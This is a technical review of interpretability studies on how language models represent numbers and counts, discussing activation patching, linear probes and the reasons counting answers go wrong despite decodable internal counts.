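In a simpler task, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that a model can have a curved arrangement of numbers and still rely on a straight direction within it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", and patched in states from a run in which the first number was 99. A successful patch made the model answer 12, not 99, because it changed which of the two positions the model treated as holding the larger number.

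At the first number, patching along the main axis of the states had little effect. Hindupur and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as often as possible. After layer 13, patching along the trained direction changed the answer in 94% of 400 test cases. At the second number, patching along the main axis changed the answer in 79%. An order score based on the main axis would therefore have measured something the comparison relies on at the second number but hardly at all at the first.

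Patching the whole state at the first number succeeded in only 7% of cases, even when only the first digit of the answer had to be right. It is odd that patching one direction works so much better than patching the full state that contains it. A trained direction can create such an effect artificially. Suppose that a state has two coordinates. The first holds the number, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Patching the whole state for 8, which is (8, 0), into a run with 2 changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal between the coordinates turns (2, 0) into (5, 3), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

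Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find shortcuts, but they present evidence that the direction is part of the model's normal computation. Retraining from a different starting point gave almost the same direction. They found an attention head in layer 14 that copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers lie along nearly perpendicular directions. When the first number differed, patching the plane of these directions succeeded in 81% of cases, close to the 82.5% for patching the whole state at that layer. Twelve neurons in the next two MLP blocks do much of the comparison, and freezing them greatly weakened the effect of the patch.

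After layer 15, a single direction at the second number encodes which number is larger. Patching this direction succeeded in every test case in which the first number differed. If the number positions lost their order in later layers, much of the comparison would therefore already be complete. However, most of this evidence is about whether these directions are sufficient, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the model needs them.

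Patching the whole state at the second number produced answers that combined the tens digit of the current second number with the units digit of the second number in the run that supplied the state. When the current numbers were 55 and 33 and the state came from a run with 55 and 70, the model answered 30. When the current numbers were 71 and 52 and the state came from a run with 71 and 89, it answered 59. Patching only the main axis usually produced the complete current number. The state at the last digit therefore seems to contain both a magnitude that the comparison uses and a digit that the model can copy into its answer.

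This is direct evidence that the two codes can coexist in the middle of a network. It may also explain why the patch at the 8 in 5678 changed the sum by only 1. Addition appears to use the digit in such a state, while comparison appears to use the magnitude, but the evidence for the two tasks comes from different models.

Hindupur and colleagues limit their claims to the task of finding a maximum and to quantities that are ordered and not cyclic. A character count is also such a quantity, so the contrast with line breaking must come from the task or the model. In line breaking, attention has to detect a particular difference through a dot product. In the maximum task, the model can add the two numbers' vectors and then compare the numbers in the MLP neurons.

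### Scoring an edit with a probe

Some studies edit a hidden state but measure the effect on a probe instead of on the model's output. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B using labels for the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code, positions in tables and the order of magnitude of numbers. For each quantity, they found the three directions along which the average states differed most. They then replaced a token's content along these directions with the content from a token that had a different label.

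In the smaller Gemma model, replacing the three chosen directions lowered the probe's accuracy on indentation from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions made almost no difference. So the information the probe needs is concentrated in those three directions, but this doesn't show that the model uses them. Bassi and Tomar leave open whether their edits would change the text a model generates.

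For numbers, even the evidence from the probes is hard to interpret.

| Model | R² before the edit | Drop after replacing the three directions | Drop after replacing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.508 | 8.24 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.92 | 20.0 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.243 | 22.2 | 3.10 |

The probe for Gemma-2-9B had failed before any edit. In Gemma-2-2B, $R^2$ fell to about −7.7, so the squared error was almost nine times the variance of the labels. Replacing one number's information with another's shouldn't do that much damage. If a perfect probe output the label of another token chosen at random, its $R^2$ would be −1, or somewhat lower if the two labels always differed. The much larger errors suggest that the edits produced states outside the range where the probe is reliable. In Qwen3-4B, even random directions caused a large drop.

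A behavioural version of the test would make the same replacement while the model answers a question about the number, then check whether the answer changes to fit the new number. This would show whether the model uses the number. The probe would still be useful for confirming that the edit had the intended effect on the state.

### What a failed edit leaves open

When an edit along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the number in a nonlinear way. If a later layer reads a digit from the angle of a point on a circle, pushing the point straight outwards changes its distance from the centre but not the digit. The model may also use another direction that the probe didn't find, especially if the probe was trained on only a few numbers. A backup pathway can compensate for the edit, or the edit can come at a layer that later tokens no longer read from.

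Patching the whole state at the same layer and token narrows down these explanations, because it changes every direction and format at once.

| Whole-state patch | Edit along the value direction | What the pattern points to |
|---|---|---|
| changes the answer | changes the answer | The model uses the value along roughly this direction |
| changes the answer | no effect | The state matters through another direction or format, or the edit was too small |
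| no effect | changes the answer | The edit works through a shortcut, or something else in the whole state counteracts it |
| no effect | no effect | Later computation no longer reads this state, or a backup makes up for the change |

The late answer position in the addition study fits the second row, because patching its whole state changed the sum but steering did not. The first number in the maximum task fits the third row, so the additional evidence about attention heads and neurons is especially important there. Cacioli reports only the edit along one direction for layer 23 of Llama, so that result could fit either the second or fourth row.

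A successful whole-state patch is ambiguous because the state carries more than the number. At the answer position, the state may contain the first digit of the answer, and patching in that digit would change the output even if the rest of the sum had disappeared. The fourth row doesn't show that the number is lost, so a claim of information loss also needs evidence that suitable decoders can no longer recover the number.

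## Counting errors: a correct number inside, a wrong answer outside

Many language models miscount the items in a short list or the letters in a word. Later layers could have lost the correct count, or it could have failed to reach the output. Counting errors can therefore be used to test the explanations against model behaviour. The prompt doesn't contain the number, so the model has to compute it. Most of the studies look for it at the answer position.

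### What right and wrong answers prove

A correct count requires a minimum of information in the hidden states, which *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows how to calculate. Suppose that the count $X$ has $M$ equally likely values, and that the model computes its answer $Y$ from a state $S$ and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The data-processing inequality and a result called Fano's inequality then give

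$$I(X;S) \ge I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is wrong. For counts from 1 to 9, a model that is right 90% of the time must have at least 2.4 of the 3.17 bits in its final state at the answer position. In earlier layers, the same minimum applies to all positions together.

At chance accuracy the minimum is 0, which rules nothing out. A model that always answered one too few would never be right, yet its answers would identify the count exactly. A wrong answer can also be the correct count of something else. In a test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a model had to give the number of r's in "strawberry" at the end of a long trace, and it answered 6, the total for the whole trace. Finding out what happened to the count inside the model in such cases takes probes and interventions.

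### A count that the output head does not pick up

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) studied models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. In the main benchmark, the models answer questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The passages also mention other animals, and their length varies independently of the count, so a probe can't predict the count from length alone.

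Most of the detailed results come from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With its output restricted to the tokens for 1 to 9, the model gave the right digit 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in most layers, including the last. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count along a direction that the output head doesn't use.

If we ignore the final normalisation, the output head gives digit $d$ the score $w_d \cdot h$, where $w_d$ is the head's row of weights for that digit. If the state $h$ moves at right angles to $w_d$ as the count rises, the score for $d$ stays the same. Garcia compared the probes' directions with the rows for number tokens and found cosines of at most 0.032 at any layer. Random directions averaged 0.013, while a probe for the token the model was about to predict reached 0.115.

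These cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the state moves. Suppose the state is $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is the count and $n$ is noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). An output row of (1, 1) is at right angles to those weights, but its score still rises by 1 when the count rises by 1. Garcia also tested the direction along which the average state moves. Its cosine with the number rows was 0.038 in the last few layers, about three times the random average but well below the figure for the predicted token.

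The cosines also don't predict which prompts the model gets wrong. On more natural prompts, such as a scene in a park followed by "How many dogs did I see?", Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was just as low, at 0.015. The comparison isn't exact, because the model could write up to 15 tokens in that test. Even so, a probe direction at right angles to the digit rows can't by itself cause a counting error.

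Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same diagnosis for counts of a single digit. They combined linear probes with a signal-to-noise ratio. Such a ratio compares the variance between counts with the variance among states for the same count. Along a single direction it determines how well a linear probe can do:

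$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a ratio of 99. Over the whole state, the ratio can be far lower. In Garcia's passages, differences among states for the same count made up 84% of the variance at the last layer, which gives a ratio of about 0.19. Probes still decoded the count almost perfectly. A number can be a small part of the overall geometry and still be easy to decode, as in layer B of the eight-number example. Sunnam and colleagues then used the probes to guide a small correction to the output head, which restored counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

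*RepProbe* (2026) extends the finding to models that take video as input. The task was to count an action's repetitions, which ranged from 1 to 20. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 clips predicted the count from the final state far more accurately than the models did in their answers. The output head is also a linear map of that state, so with different weights it could have given the same answers as the classifier.

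### Two repairs and what their difference implies

Garcia tried to repair Qwen3-8B in two ways. The first retrained only the nine rows of the output head for the digits 1 to 9. The second used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to add small trainable matrices to the query and value weights of the attention layers. The table gives the accuracy on the passages.

| Version of the model | Only digits compete | All tokens compete | Free generation |
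|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The LoRA figure for free generation averages five runs that mixed three tasks. Three runs on the passages alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%. On other tasks, when the answer was chosen from digits alone, the new output rows raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting letters in a word and from 57.7% to 99.2% for list lengths. They reached 100% on addition, but the unmodified model already scored 93.3%.

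Retraining the output rows doesn't change the hidden state from which the model produces its first answer token. The success of this repair therefore shows that the state already contained the count in a form that a linear output head could use. But the nine trained rows are in effect a linear probe built into the model, so the repair mostly confirms the earlier probe results.

The failure in free generation has more to do with format than with the count. Qwen3-8B tends to begin with text such as "Let's see, I need to count", and better digit rows don't help while it is writing words. When Garcia blocked all non-digit tokens during generation, the repaired model was right 59.2% of the time and the original 14.2%. The 60.3% and the 0.0% in the table can't describe the same weights on the same prompts, because greedy generation always starts with the highest-scoring of all tokens. Garcia also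 trained a separate set of rows to score higher than the strongest non-digit token, and these rows probably account for the 60.3%.

Another test separated the choice of which digit to write from the choice to write a digit at all. Multiplying all nine digit rows by 3 keeps the ranking among the digits but changes their scores relative to other tokens. With all tokens allowed, this raised accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, almost exactly the model's accuracy in that test with only digits allowed. Digits lose to spaces and line breaks because their rows are short, and the wrong digit ranks first among the nine because of the rows' directions.

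LoRA works in free generation because it changes the hidden states, so the model can both start with a digit and choose the right one. For the same reason, its success can't show what the original states contained. At the last layer, it raised the probe's $R^2$ from 0.974 to 0.998. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an $R^2$ of 0.974 leaves a typical error of about 0.4, so rounding the probe's prediction would give the wrong digit about a fifth of the time if the errors were normally distributed. At 0.998, rounding would almost never give the wrong digit. LoRA's change to attention therefore made the encoded count more precise, as well as easier for the output head to use.

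The repair also doesn't prove that attention was at fault. With one run each, LoRA on the MLP blocks alone reached 96.0% in free generation, compared with 63.5% for LoRA on the query and value weights. Garcia argues that the MLP version improved the model's general capacity, since the correct digit still ranked poorly when the output head was applied to the last layer. But the paper's other measurements of this rank in the unmodified model range from about 9th to about 55,000th, so the ranks are a weak basis for choosing between the explanations.

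### Counts that lie too close together

The retrained output rows were right at least 92% of the time for counts of 1 and 2, but only 31% to 51% for counts from 4 to 8, and 72% for 9. They may fail because the states for neighbouring counts lie close together. This is likelier than Garcia's explanation, competition from other tokens, because only digits competed in this test. If the counts lie along a line, 1 and 9 each have a neighbour on only one side, while every digit in between must score highest within a narrow range.

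In *Count Me If You Can*, also an ICML 2026 paper, Bai and Mehrotra found such crowding in two models with about 30 billion parameters. The centroids (average states) of neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those of neighbouring low counts. The states for high counts also spread over more dimensions and became unstable near the output. The models counted small numbers accurately and failed as the numbers grew, so here worse geometry does accompany worse behaviour. Yet a linear probe could recover the correct count when the model's answer was wrong.

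Distance alone doesn't determine whether two counts are hard to tell apart, because states for the same count also vary. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore measured relative noise. For the neighbouring counts $n$ and $n+1$, it is

$$\eta_n = \frac{s_n}{\left|\mu_{n+1} - \mu_n\right|}$$

where $\mu_n$ is the average position of the states for $n$ along a direction that separates the two counts, and $s_n$ is the pooled standard deviation within each count. The study chose the direction on one set of prompts and measured the noise on another. For counts up to 10, relative noise was about 8 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom, in both a Qwen and a Gemma model.

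Relative noise strongly affects a decoder's accuracy. With a relative noise of 0.2, a boundary halfway between two counts is 2.5 standard deviations from each average, so about 0.6% of normally distributed states fall on the wrong side. With 1.6, the boundary is only 0.31 standard deviations away, and about 38% of states fall on the wrong side.

Part of the crowding may come from the logarithmic spacing that many models use for numbers. If counts were spaced logarithmically and the noise were the same everywhere, relative noise would be about 4.5 times as high at the top of this range as at the bottom. That is close to the lower ends of the study's uncertainty intervals, 4.8 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. The rest could come from extra noise as the model gathers more items. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* suggests this but does not establish it, and also leaves open whether the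 model uses the direction that was measured.

An order score based on average states can miss crowding, because the averages for 9 and 10 can be in the right order even if most individual states are hard to tell apart.

On long enough lists, even the order of the readings can break down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fitted linear readouts on the range that six models counted reliably, then applied them to longer lists. At the earliest layer tested, the reading still rose with the true count, though more slowly than within the reliable range. At the last layer, it fell as the count rose, in all six models. This is some of the best evidence that late states deteriorate while early ones still track the number. But a linear readout would also fall if the late states still encoded the count along a curve that bends back, so a probe trained on the longer lists might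 still recover it.

In other cases the model never has the right count, so no change to the output head could correct the error. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) had Gemma 2 2B write out its counting step by step. The model sometimes skipped items or counted them twice, and in one example it counted 7 items when there were 6.

To test what causes the high-count errors, Bai and Mehrotra suppressed late MLP blocks, which improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% while preserving it on low ones. This shows that the blocks contribute to the errors, but not necessarily by crowding the states, because suppressing a block that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer could also improve accuracy.

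### Late blocks that favour another answer

Two studies claim to have found such interference. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama's answers were close to random.

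At the last token of the word, linear probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. At the last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80%, which Datta and colleagues describe as moderate information loss on the way to the answer position. They used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the final MLP block by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP block alone widened it by about 7.5 points.

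The gap between the two answers can widen without the suppression of the correct answer that Datta and colleagues describe. Suppose the logit lens gives the wrong answer 2% and the correct one 1% in a middle layer, because most of the probability is still on words. If the final layers shift the probability to digits, the figures might become 60% and 30%. The gap has then grown from 1 to 30 points, although the correct answer is 30 times as likely as before and the ratio between the two hasn't changed. The analysis also covers only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to lead by the end. Activation patching provides better evidence of suppression, because replacing the output of one attention head in Qwen's final layer with its output from a run with the original prompt made the correct answer less likely.

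The letter probes can also rely on word length, because long words tend to contain a given letter more often. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared its probes with a baseline that used only properties of the word. On its first counting task, the probes beat the baseline in just 2 of 16 models. After the researchers matched the words for length and removed two other shortcuts, the probes beat it in 14. Most models therefore do seem to contain information about letter counts, but a raw accuracy of 80% overstates how much. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, which prevents memorisation but still lets a probe use length.

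*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced wrong answers to particular MLP blocks. The models had to count the occurrences of a repeated word, such as "apple", in a list. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In the three models that failed, the logit lens showed that the prediction settled on the wrong number at an MLP block 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Linear probes still recovered the true count at those blocks with an $R^2$ of 0.95 or more.

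Each additional "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could predict the count from the position of the last token even if the model never counted the apples. Varying the number of apples in prompts of equal length would rule this out.

The interventions give different results for the two Llama models. Venkatesh set the suspect block's output to zero in the smaller model, while the most effective edit in the larger one replaced the block's output with its average over lists of different words.

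| True count | Llama-3.2-1B, normal answer | Llama-3.2-1B, block removed | Llama-3.2-3B, block replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the larger model, the edited answers stayed within one of the true count. This is good evidence that the block was suppressing an approximate count that could otherwise reach the output. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also restored the right answer for ten items and reversed the block's push towards 14.

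In the smaller model, removing the block never corrected an error, and it made the one correct answer wrong. Just before the block, the logit lens ranked 12 highest for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the block replaced one fixed answer with another. These results show only that the block influences which wrong answer the model gives, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting a correctly encoded count. Each condition was also tested with only one prompt.

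### The same mistake in different models

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all counting errors have one cause, in which case a repair that works in one model should work in another that makes the same mistake. Seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters were given the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Several models often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, was always right about lists of ten common words but was right only 5% of the time about lists of eleven. A Llama model usually answered too low, and an OLMo model favoured a few mid-range numbers.

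When a model answered wrongly, linear probes at the last layer recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common true count among those cases. Comparison questions showed a similar gap between the probes' results and the models' answers. Prompt length may have helped these probes too, since lists of common words get longer with every item. The models did better on lists of random strings, even though each string took about four times as many tokens, so splitting items into more tokens doesn't seem to explain why counting was hard.

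Ait Hou and colleagues then multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5. This corrected about 20% of the wrong answers for odd lengths in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but under 6% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, the edit fixed 84 answers but broke 182. Steering the hidden states directly worked on all three models but made them worse at even lengths. A late block can therefore affect an error without being a faulty part that you can simply switch off.

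### Which failures lose the number, and for which decoder

Three kinds of failure can turn a correct count into a wrong answer: a misaligned readout, crowded states and overwriting. A misaligned readout and overwriting can leave identical final states. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the output head reads only the second. With a misaligned readout, the count $c$ stays in the first coordinate and the second always holds 8, so the state is $(c,\ 8)$ and the model answers 8. With overwriting, the state is $(c,\ c)$ until a late block adds $8 - c$ to the second coordinate, which also gives $(c,\ 8)$.

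A probe on the final state recovers the count perfectly in both cases, and a new output head would correct the answer in both, so neither the probe nor Garcia's repair of the nine rows can distinguish them. Removing the late block does distinguish them, because it restores the right answer only if the block was overwriting the count. By this test, Llama-3.2-3B fits overwriting fairly well, but Llama-3.2-1B doesn't.

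Overwriting can also destroy the only copy of the count. If the first coordinate didn't exist, the final state would be 8 for every count, and no decoder could recover the count from it. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that such an exact collision is practically impossible in a real language model, but the remaining difference between states could be too small to use.

| Failure | Linear probe on the final state | Edit that should help | Decoders that lose the count |
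|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned readout | succeeds | new output rows | the model's own output head |
| Crowded states | confuses neighbouring counts | wider spacing or less noise in earlier layers | any decoder that can't remove the noise |
| Overwriting with another copy left | succeeds | removing the late block | the model's own output head |
| Overwriting of the only copy | fails | removing the late block | practically all, at that position |

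If the model's own output head is the only decoder that matters, all of these failures are information loss. With a linear decoder that can be retrained, a misaligned readout loses no information. Crowding loses some, since a decoder may still recover that a count is about 9 but not whether it is 9 or 10. The high probe scores in most of these studies are therefore evidence against a complete loss of the number at the answer position, but weaker evidence against a loss of precision.

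A count that a probe can read may also be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, changing the readable coordinate at the final token didn't change the answer. Shifting the count at every item's position from the middle layers onward did change it in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. For lists longer than the models could count reliably, the effect was at most 0.1. The count that affects the answer therefore seems to be spread over the items, at least in those three models.
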